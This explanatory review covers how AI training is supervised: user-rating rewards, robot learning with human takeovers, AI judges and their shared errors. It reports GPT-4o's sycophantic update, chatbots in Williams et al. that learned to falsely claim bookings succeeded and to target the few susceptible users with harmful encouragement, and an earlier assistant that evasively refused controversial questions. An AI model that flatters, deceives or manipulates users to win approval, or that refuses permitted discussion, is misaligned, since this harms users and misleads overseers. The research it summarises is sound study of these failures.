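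On 29 April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a more specific account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

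Attributing the episode to thumbs-up data alone is therefore too simple. OpenAI described its assessment as early, and neither account includes an experiment that removed only the ratings.

The failure of the tests is better documented. Automatic evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and released the update.

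The A/B test was unlikely to settle the question because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had been trained partly to earn good ratings, which it did. Teams that train on user reactions need at least one measure of user benefit that is kept out of the reward, for the same reason that they need a held-out reward model.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with personality, reliability or honesty, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

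The episode supports Cursor in one respect, because real use revealed within about two days what the company's own tests had missed. But the release had already reached everyone by then, and the ratings collected beforehand had suggested the opposite.

The claim is probably truest for work like programming, where users tend to find out when code is broken and have good reason to object. It probably holds less well for flattery, because users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain. Even in programming, users can happily keep code without noticing that it has a security hole.

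### When only a few users are easy to mislead

Averages over all users can also hide harm to a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

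In a therapy setting, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data during training had little effect, and filtering out bad conversations with another model sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

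Language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to be exploitable, so these experiments don't measure how often this happens in real products. They still show why reading a few conversations isn't enough. If 2% of conversations go wrong, a person who reads 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none of them, and would have to read about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Looking separately at the groups most likely to be vulnerable would be a better use of the same time.

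A slower schedule leaves more time for such checks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. Eight of them came after the model's public launch. The developers tracked engagement in A/B tests, used human comparisons and standard benchmarks, and counted rule violations and mistaken refusals. Engagement alone would have the same weakness as the heart emoji, since people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

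### Longer tasks bring the delay back

Composer's five-hour cycle was possible because its users usually responded within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer jobs in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. Feedback would be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

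Suppose a job takes eight hours. If Cursor keeps updating every five hours, each judgement concerns a version that has already been replaced once or twice. Automatic training systems can cope with larger gaps, but Jackson and colleagues warn that live rewards are noisy even with fresh data, and that older data raises the risk of over-optimisation. If Cursor waits for each job to finish before updating, it can make fewer than three updates a day. Either way, a user who once gave feedback every hour now gives it once in a working day, so the company needs about eight times as many users to collect the same number of judgements.

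A complete result is better evidence of whether the agent was useful, but it makes it harder to tell which actions were right, because a long job can involve hundreds of tool calls and receive only one verdict. AlphaGo Zero had the same problem with lost games and solved it by playing millions more. Dong and colleagues expect the problem to grow when work lasts days or weeks, because it becomes unclear which of the model's proposals contributed to the final code.

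One response is to collect smaller signals along the way. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat whatever follows each action as feedback on it, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message. A separate model rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the user's reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", that model also turns it into a hint. Training then moves the agent towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint. The rating and training run alongside the service, so users never wait for an update.

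In simulations with users from different professions, the agent adapted to a user's preferences after about ten sessions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies a similar idea to real chat logs by learning from the messages people sent after an answer, and reports better instruction-following with no loss of other abilities. Both methods learn more from each conversation, but they depend on a model to interpret what the user meant. During an eight-hour job, the user may send no messages until the end, in which case the only signals along the way come from tests and error messages.

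## Supervising robots that learn on real hardware

A robot arm that pushes a memory card into a computer's motherboard needs about five seconds per attempt, so it can make roughly 750 attempts an hour. AlphaZero played nearly twice that many games of chess every second. Extra processors don't make the arm move faster, and each extra robot needs its own hardware and workspace.

Human supervision slows training less on a real robot than in a simulator. Saunders and colleagues had to slow an Atari game down so that a person could block dangerous actions, but a robot already moves at a speed people can follow, so someone can watch an entire 90-minute run without making it longer. Bad attempts also do more harm on a real robot, because they use up real time and can break things. A person who cuts a hopeless attempt short can therefore make training faster.

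### Taking over the controls

The best-known example is HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an operator prepares and supervises a run:

1. The operator steers the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes. A small network learns from the camera images to recognise success, usually with over 95% accuracy, and its verdict is the reward.
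2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions, and then hands control back.

The system keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for practice. It saves the operator's takeovers in both, but the policy's own actions only in the practice store. Each update takes half its examples from each store. If the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps and the practice store 30,000, the system is 11 times as likely to pick a given step of a takeover as a given step of the policy's own practice.

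HIL-SERL doesn't simply copy the takeovers. It learns Q, the total future reward it expects from an action, by moving each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The factor γ is below 1, so a success that takes fewer steps is worth more. If an operator rescues the arm by a clumsy route, the policy can learn from the rescue and still switch to a quicker route once it finds one.

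Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with human corrections to train robots on tasks that included assembling parts of a computer, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf. Every reinforcement-learning policy succeeded in all of its test trials, usually 100 per task. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the slowest, which fitted a timing belt with two arms, took six. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. On most tasks they had received a comparable number of corrections, so the difference came largely from how the system used the corrections. The reinforcement-learning policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6.

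To find out how much the takeovers mattered, the researchers removed them from three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations to compensate:

| Task | No human help | 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | Full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Takeovers were decisive on the two tasks that require constant small adjustments. Flipping is quick and hard for a person to correct halfway through, and demonstrations were enough. For another fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues used demonstrations but no takeovers.

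Luo and colleagues found that policies improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the system then overestimates how good the earlier situations were. Operators intervened for long stretches at first, then more briefly, and had stopped intervening by the end of training. But someone still had to watch the robot and, on some tasks, put the parts back after each attempt.

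Each of these policies learned one task from scratch, in surroundings that varied little. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for much longer tasks. More recent work tries to get more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, shapes the system's value estimates around the actions the operator chose.

### Practice and corrections at Physical Intelligence

Researchers have also applied interventions to *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several such systems. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to improve its vision-language-action model through practice. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations.

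The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert ready to take over. People then label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function V, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty for failing, so V is the negative of the steps remaining. The system judges an action by what happens over the next 50 steps:

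$$A = -50 + V(\text{50 steps later}) - V(\text{now})$$

Suppose V predicts that folding a shirt will take another 400 steps. If it predicts 320 more after 50 steps, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction, and A is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30. If the shirt gets crumpled and the prediction rises to 420 instead, A is −70.

The system marks an action as positive if A exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, then trains the model on both kinds with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is working, the system sets this input to positive. It also marks every expert correction as positive, which assumes that the expert's action is always better than the robot's.

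Practice more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made per hour and roughly halved its failures. The espresso data came from 414 attempts without an expert's help and 429 with corrections. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Practice led to a similar improvement in folding a wide range of laundry.

Amin and colleagues say that corrections help with large mistakes and with finding solutions the robot wouldn't discover alone. But taking over disrupts the robot's work, experts correct inconsistently, and corrections can't easily improve details such as overall speed. As the robot approached the expert's pace at folding T-shirts and shorts, useful corrections became hard to give, so the researchers used none for that task. Two rounds of 300 unaided attempts still raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%.

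The experiments don't show how much of the espresso improvement came from corrections, because the researchers didn't run the task without them. In another test, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. The main text describes this as learning without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it, so the result is poor evidence that practice alone is enough.

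People still do a lot of work in this system. In each round of a cardboard-box task, the robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. If every attempt took the full ten minutes allowed, a round would take 160 robot-hours, or about 53 hours on three robots, and the experts would spend 60 hours supervising. People also label the results and reset the scene. But experts need to attend only some of the attempts, so their number doesn't have to grow in proportion to the amount of practice.

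### Remote answers that only steer exploration

An operator has to be paying attention at the right moment. *HuGE* (human-guided exploration) lets people help whenever they like. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, showed people two situations that the robot had already reached and asked which was closer to the goal. A network learned from these comparisons to estimate each situation's distance from the goal, f. The robot then picks a situation s to return to, with probability

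$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha f(s')}}$$

where the sum covers all the candidate situations and α sets how much to trust the estimates. After returning there, the robot acts at random for a while and may get a little further.

The comparisons affect where the robot explores, but the policy learns by imitating the robot's actual trips, not by maximising a score based on the comparisons. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hallway, the system relabels the trip as an example of how to reach the hallway and trains the policy to imitate it. Once the robot has reached the kitchen a few times, it has correct examples of that too, regardless of how people compared the places along the way.

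If two candidate situations have estimated distances of 1 and 3, and α is 1, the robot returns to the nearer one 88% of the time. If people's mistakes have swapped the two estimates, it still returns to the right one 12% of the time. The mistakes slow it down, but everything it learns about reaching either situation is still correct. A policy trained to maximise a reward based on the same mistaken answers would learn to go to the wrong situation and stay there.

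Late answers also do little harm. They stay useful after the policy has changed, as do the comparisons used to train a reward model, and the robot explores with its current estimates while it waits.

This protection works only when someone can specify the goal as a situation to reach, such as a bowl in a corner, but not a graceful backflip. Torne and colleagues argue that the policy still converges on a solution when feedback is wrong or missing, but on a real robot that could take too long to be practical.

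For a task in a simulated kitchen, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers, taking under four seconds each. Their answers worked better than computer-generated ones and better than 1,670 answers from four people, although the larger group also gave about 1,000 more. After five demonstrations, a real robot learned to pick up and place an object over 20 hours with about 130 answers, which would take less than nine minutes to give at four seconds each. A drawing task took 150 answers over six hours.

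Torne and colleagues also varied how often the system requested human feedback. More frequent requests used more labels in total, but the robot succeeded after fewer steps. Infrequent requests make sense in a simulator, where steps run quickly, but on a real robot a few more minutes of labelling could save hours of practice.

HuGE assumes that each episode starts from the same place, so on a real robot someone may have to keep putting things back. Its successor, GEAR, has the robot alternate between heading for the goal and returning to the start. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, found that HuGE often failed without these manual resets because it chose promising places that the robot couldn't reach from its current position. GEAR chooses only among places that past experience suggests the robot can reach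 from there, and explores at random if there are none.

A wheeled robot learned to cross a cluttered room with 453 answers from 40 online workers over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl between two corners with 200 answers from 22 workers in one hour. Both started with about ten demonstrations. The workers received $0.50 for 12 questions. In a related simulated experiment, four of the 12 were checks for careless answers. If the same was true for the wheeled robot, its 453 answers would have cost about $28.

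Someone still had to free the bowl from a corner about every half hour. Both robots also relied on a camera system that tracked their positions and needed careful tuning. Most importantly, a worker who answers an hour later can't stop a robot from hitting something, and Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration among the method's limitations.

### Replacing the operator with one demonstration

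Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that systems like HIL-SERL have a "human bottleneck". Operators get tired, react at different speeds and must be paid for every hour of training, so the need for their constant presence limits how long training can run and on how many robots. They studied when operators intervene and replaced the operators with a set of rules called AutoSERL.

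The rules all use a single demonstration. A window moves forward along the demonstrated path as the robot works. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the system guides it to that point, unless this would move it backwards. If the robot gets stuck while touching the target object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the system turns off all help.

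Liu and colleagues measured how long each method took to train a policy that succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

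HIL-SERL used 20 demonstrations per task and AutoSERL used one. An earlier system with 20 demonstrations and no interventions never succeeded on four of the tasks in the time AutoSERL needed. So interventions still mattered, but on these tasks they didn't have to come from a person.

The policy also became faster than its teacher, completing the power-plug task in 54 steps where the demonstration took 99. Training used a discount factor of 0.97, which makes a success after 54 steps worth about four times as much as one after 99. In the drawer task, when the researchers left the interventions on throughout training, performance peaked and then declined. Too much help from a person or a program can therefore hold a policy back.

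The comparison covers a narrower range of conditions than the argument does. Each task started from the same position every time, and HIL-SERL's times depend partly on how skilled its operators are. All six HIL-SERL runs together took less than four hours, so operator fatigue was hardly a constraint. The objection is stronger for a company that wants to train 100 robots at once, because it would need up to 100 operators to watch them.

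Besides the demonstration, AutoSERL needs someone to choose the recovery points on the path, and people decided whether attempts had succeeded. The method covers tasks in which the robot brings a held object to a single target, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one path isn't enough when things can go wrong in many ways. A plug mostly gets stuck in a few predictable places, but a robot folding laundry can fail in ways that no single demonstration covers, so an expert who can recognise a new problem is harder to replace there.

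### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

People may already be working next to the robot in a warehouse or factory. They could judge its behaviour, so nobody would need to hire an operator, but they have their own work to do. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the robot should ask for feedback or wait for people to volunteer it.

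In a virtual-reality workshop, 44 people sorted crates while a robot carried the crates to and from a conveyor belt. Participants answered "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group saw the question after every third delivery, while the other could open it whenever they wanted.

| Measure | Robot asks | Person volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
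| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

Asking produced 76% more answers, and the researchers found no credible difference in mental effort or in the time spent on each answer. But the volunteered answers corresponded much more closely than the requested ones to how safe people later said in a questionnaire that they had felt. There was also weak evidence that the volunteered answers better reflected how close the robot had come to hitting the person.

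A rough calculation suggests why more answers needn't mean more information. When the robot asks, 93% of the yes-or-no answers are positive, so each contains at most 0.37 bits. When people volunteer answers, 78% are positive, which raises the limit to 0.76 bits. Multiplying by the number of answers gives at most about 3.4 bits per person when the robot asks and 4.0 when people volunteer. People also choose when to volunteer an answer, and the timing helps to show what it is about.

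The design of the questions may explain part of the difference. The robots asked them just after finishing a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. They stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so their distance was always "sufficient" in the sense that they never hit people. The robots followed ordinary navigation software and didn't learn from the answers, so the study measured the quality of the feedback, not whether it would train a better robot.

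Voluntary feedback also depends on people bothering to give it. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of their original 48 participants because they gave no feedback at all. A workplace system could keep the button always available and occasionally ask someone a question soon after the robot passes close to them, to also collect feedback from people who would never press the button.

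## Replacing human judges with AI judges

*AI feedback* uses a model's judgements in place of human labels. A language model can compare two written answers in seconds, while crowdworkers can take two days to return a batch of comparisons. A team that wants more comparisons can run more copies of the model, so labelling speeds up with added hardware, as scoring does in Go.

### How a model labels a pair

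Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a typical procedure for using a language model to judge summaries. The model receives instructions on what makes a good summary, a Reddit post and two summaries of it. It writes out its reasoning, and the researchers then record the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the preferred summary. They repeat this with the summaries swapped and average the results. If the model gives summary A 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label for A is 0.7.

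Training then continues as it would with human labels. The reward model uses the same loss, but its targets are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of the 1 and 0 that a person's choice would give. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores.

When an AI model does the judging, people write its instructions and check a sample of the results instead of judging each case. If they change their minds about what makes a good answer, they can edit a sentence in the instructions and have the model relabel everything overnight.

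### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions at all. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would explain its refusals. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages.

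In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. The new version advised against the idea and mentioned privacy and the law. After several such rounds, they trained a model to imitate the final versions.

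In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. A reward model learned from these choices and from human labels for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only the human labels for harm.

Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on AI labels about harm to ones trained on human labels. But the researchers had told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which human raters could also have followed.

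The principles are also easier to inspect than human labels, because anyone can read ten principles and object to one, while tens of thousands of labels are too many to read and work out what standard they imply. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

### AI and human labels on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly, and people judged the resulting policies:

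| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance, but the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Labelling a pair of summaries with GPT-4 would have cost about $0.06, including a second request with the summaries in reverse order. A person would have cost $0.67 at the list price of Google's labelling service.

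The labelling model agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while human raters agreed with each other about 73–77% of the time. The comparison favours the model because the researchers tested it only on pairs where a person had been confident. A much smaller labeller agreed with people only 63% of the time, but people still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time.

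The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model and having the small labeller score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This raised the figure from 68% to 74%. It also avoids relying on a reward model that has learned only from old answers. However, a language model has to judge every answer the policy produces, which takes more computing than running a compact reward model.

### Rubrics and judges that reason

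A general principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" leaves a lot to the judge. A *rubric* instead lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such lists as the reward for reinforcement learning, with a weight w for each criterion and c equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a question about sudden chest pain, a doctor might give a weight of 5 to telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 to asking about other symptoms and 2 to using plain words. An answer that tells the user in plain words to call an ambulance, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores 0.7.

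Katya, the former journalist who worked for Mercor, wrote rubrics of this kind. Three hours of that work cost $135 at her advertised rate, but the rubric can score every answer the policy writes to the prompt. If training produces 500 answers, her time costs 27 cents per answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using expert-written rubrics as rewards to train models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters to follow complex instructions.

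AI judges have improved, particularly at tasks with a right answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively better, GPT-4o from 2024 chose correctly 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026 96%. On MT-Bench, where the aim is to match people's preferences, the same two models scored 83% and 85%. People disagree with each other, which probably limits how high MT-Bench scores can go.

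Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in January and made it free for anyone to reuse. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. The constitution relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but it keeps a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

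### Measured biases of AI judges

In tests by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge, although AI judges have a reputation for preferring long answers. The order of the answers did affect some judges. When each answer appeared once in each position, the least biased judge chose the two positions almost equally often, while the most biased, a small model, chose one position 69% of the time. Asking twice with the order swapped and averaging the verdicts mostly cancels out this bias.

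Swapping the order of two answers doesn't correct a bias toward formatting, because each answer keeps its formatting in either position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time. Two human judges chose it 57% of the time on average.

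Judges also favour their own writing. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other judges did. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the names were visible. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it either. The judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would write, whether or not its author is named.

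The most extreme disagreement between human and AI judges comes from literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written drafts first, but an AI judge gave those drafts an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Taken literally, those scores mean the judge would prefer a human draft in about one comparison in 280,000. But the judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a draft covered the right papers.

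*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the model in training may learn to exploit these biases, so they matter more in training than in a one-off test. A small length bias in a test is therefore only partly reassuring.

### Why shared errors are worse than random ones

A judge that mislabels 20% of pairs at random will still pick the sound answer in about 800 of 1,000 comparisons between sound answers and confident but wrong ones. The reward model therefore learns the right ranking, and more labels make that ranking more reliable.

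Suppose an AI judge always prefers one kind of wrong answer to the correct one. That kind of answer appears in 20% of pairs, and the judge labels the other pairs correctly, so it is right 80% of the time. Collecting more labels still reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model, and the policy learns to write that kind of answer because it gets a high score.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, analyse this mathematically. If a training update uses only N AI labels, its expected squared error is

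$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

where σ² measures the random variation between labels and B is the systematic error. Extra labels shrink only the second term. If σ² is 1 and B is 0.1, even an unlimited number of AI labels leaves an error of 0.01. A hundred human labels with the same random variation and no systematic error would do equally well.

In one experiment, a reward model trained on human labels for 5% of the data was 66% accurate. Adding labels from an AI teacher that agreed with people 82% of the time raised accuracy to 71%. Adding labels from a teacher that agreed with people only 66% of the time lowered it to 64%, which was worse than using the human labels alone.

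Frankel and colleagues then had the AI teacher label the human-labelled pairs too, to estimate how much its errors distorted training. Their method, which relies more on the human labels when that distortion is large, reached 76% with the better teacher and 73% with the worse one. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also uses a small set of human labels to correct AI labels, and reports better results than simply mixing the two.

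In another test by Frankel and colleagues, 5% human labels plus corrected AI labels beat 30% human labels alone, 72% to 68%. But they simulated the AI teacher by flipping 10% of the correct labels at random, and random errors are the less harmful kind.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

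$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

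Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even judges of a different type tended to make the same mistakes as language models.

The most damaging errors are those the judge shares with the model in training. When both would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. They also underestimate stronger models, because they reject correct answers to questions they get wrong themselves. A policy that has become more accurate than its judge could therefore lose reward for correct answers.

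A judge can still be useful after the policy catches up with it, because judging an answer can be easier than writing a good one. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model that training started from, and people still preferred the trained version's replies 66% of the time. The limit applies to questions on which the judge is consistently wrong.

### What 6% human labels would cost

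If AI labels are mostly right, a team could use its human raters only for the pairs the AI mislabels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4o labelled the pairs, and the system trained a reward model on those labels. Where the reward model contradicted GPT-4o's label or scored the two answers almost equally, GPT-4o had probably made a mistake, so the system sent some of those pairs to human raters. It then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and the AI labels that seemed most likely to be correct, and repeated the process.

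The researchers ran this on a random quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label all of it. Human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The table's estimates assume two minutes and $1.30 per human label, the price Banerjee and colleagues estimated, and $0.06 per AI label, the price Lee and colleagues gave. The last column shows how often another AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

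| Labels | Human labels | Rating time | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 0 | 0 | $9,700 | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on a random 6% | 9,660 | 322 hours | $21,600 | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on a targeted 6% | 9,660 | 322 hours | $15,000 | 58.1% |
| People only | 161,000 | 5,370 hours | $209,000 | 55.7% |

Targeted selection costs less than random selection here because GPT-4o labels only a quarter of the pairs. It costs about 93% less than using only human labellers. But it needs six rounds of labelling, so the team would spend 12 days waiting if each round took two days.

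The experiment has a serious weakness, though, because its simulated human raters always gave the answer that is easiest for a reward model to learn. Their labels came from an existing dataset, and the researchers had first reversed the quarter of them that disagreed with a reward model trained on the full dataset. They did this to remove raters' mistakes, and training on the reversed labels did produce a better model. But real raters would make mistakes, probably most often on the difficult pairs that the system sends them.

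### When the hard cases go to real people

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and an AI judge 65.3%. The groups and the AI judge often failed on different questions, so a perfect system for choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time.

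None of the systems they built came close. Across 260 combinations of settings, the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources alone. One difficulty is that neither people's confidence nor the AI's is a reliable sign of who is right. Another is that the raters were right on only 36.7% of the questions the AI got wrong. Sending them all of the AI's mistakes would therefore have fixed only that share, whereas in Xu and colleagues' simulation it would have fixed every mistake.

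AI help made the raters worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When they saw three possible answers from the AI, each with a short argument, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions the AI had got wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. On detailed unsafe plans, where a missed error matters most, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

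Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters the evidence without the AI's verdict, or asking for their judgement before showing them any advice. They cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw only search results and evidence.

*CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, keeps people's judgements independent in a different way. Five AI judges vote on each pair of crops. Two people check the pair if the vote is unanimous, four if the leading option is at least two votes ahead, and six if the vote is closer. These people never see the AI votes, and their majority decides the label, so the AI judges affect only how much human time a pair gets. At least two people look at every pair, so they can still catch a mistake that all five AI judges share.

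Other designs give people a smaller share of the work. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system at an online retailer that accepts a quick AI label when it looks reliable, runs longer reasoning when that is likely to help, and sends the rest to people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the AI judges see similar pairs already labelled by people before judging a new one, so a single human label can influence many AI labels.

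### What people still have to decide

Paying hurried raters for routine comparisons is now hard to justify. In Shi and colleagues' tests, an AI judge was slightly more accurate than three such raters together, and it costs a few cents and answers immediately. With an AI judge, Asghari and colleagues' 313 rounds of questions would take hours instead of months. The objection that supervision slows self-play is much weaker when the supervisor is a program.

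Someone still has to decide what an AI judge should reward and check that the judge rewards it. Comparing AI judges with each other doesn't reveal errors they all share, and people are the best available source of independent judgements. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and an AI's, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased judge could do the most harm.

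Those experts also need to check some of the cases on which the AI judges agree. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time. If experts reviewed 400 unanimous verdicts with a similar error rate, they would expect to find about 36 mistakes. The review would take 200 hours at half an hour per verdict. If experts saw only the disputed cases, they would find none of these mistakes.

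## Training on automatic checks and self-play without a human judge

A *verifiable reward* is a score that comes from an automatic check, so it doesn't depend on AI judges, which can share a mistake. For a maths problem with a known answer, the check compares the model's answer with the right one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A program that crashes fails the test, whichever model wrote it. For a proof written in a formal language, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. These checks provide a reward without a human judge, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero by determining who won each game.

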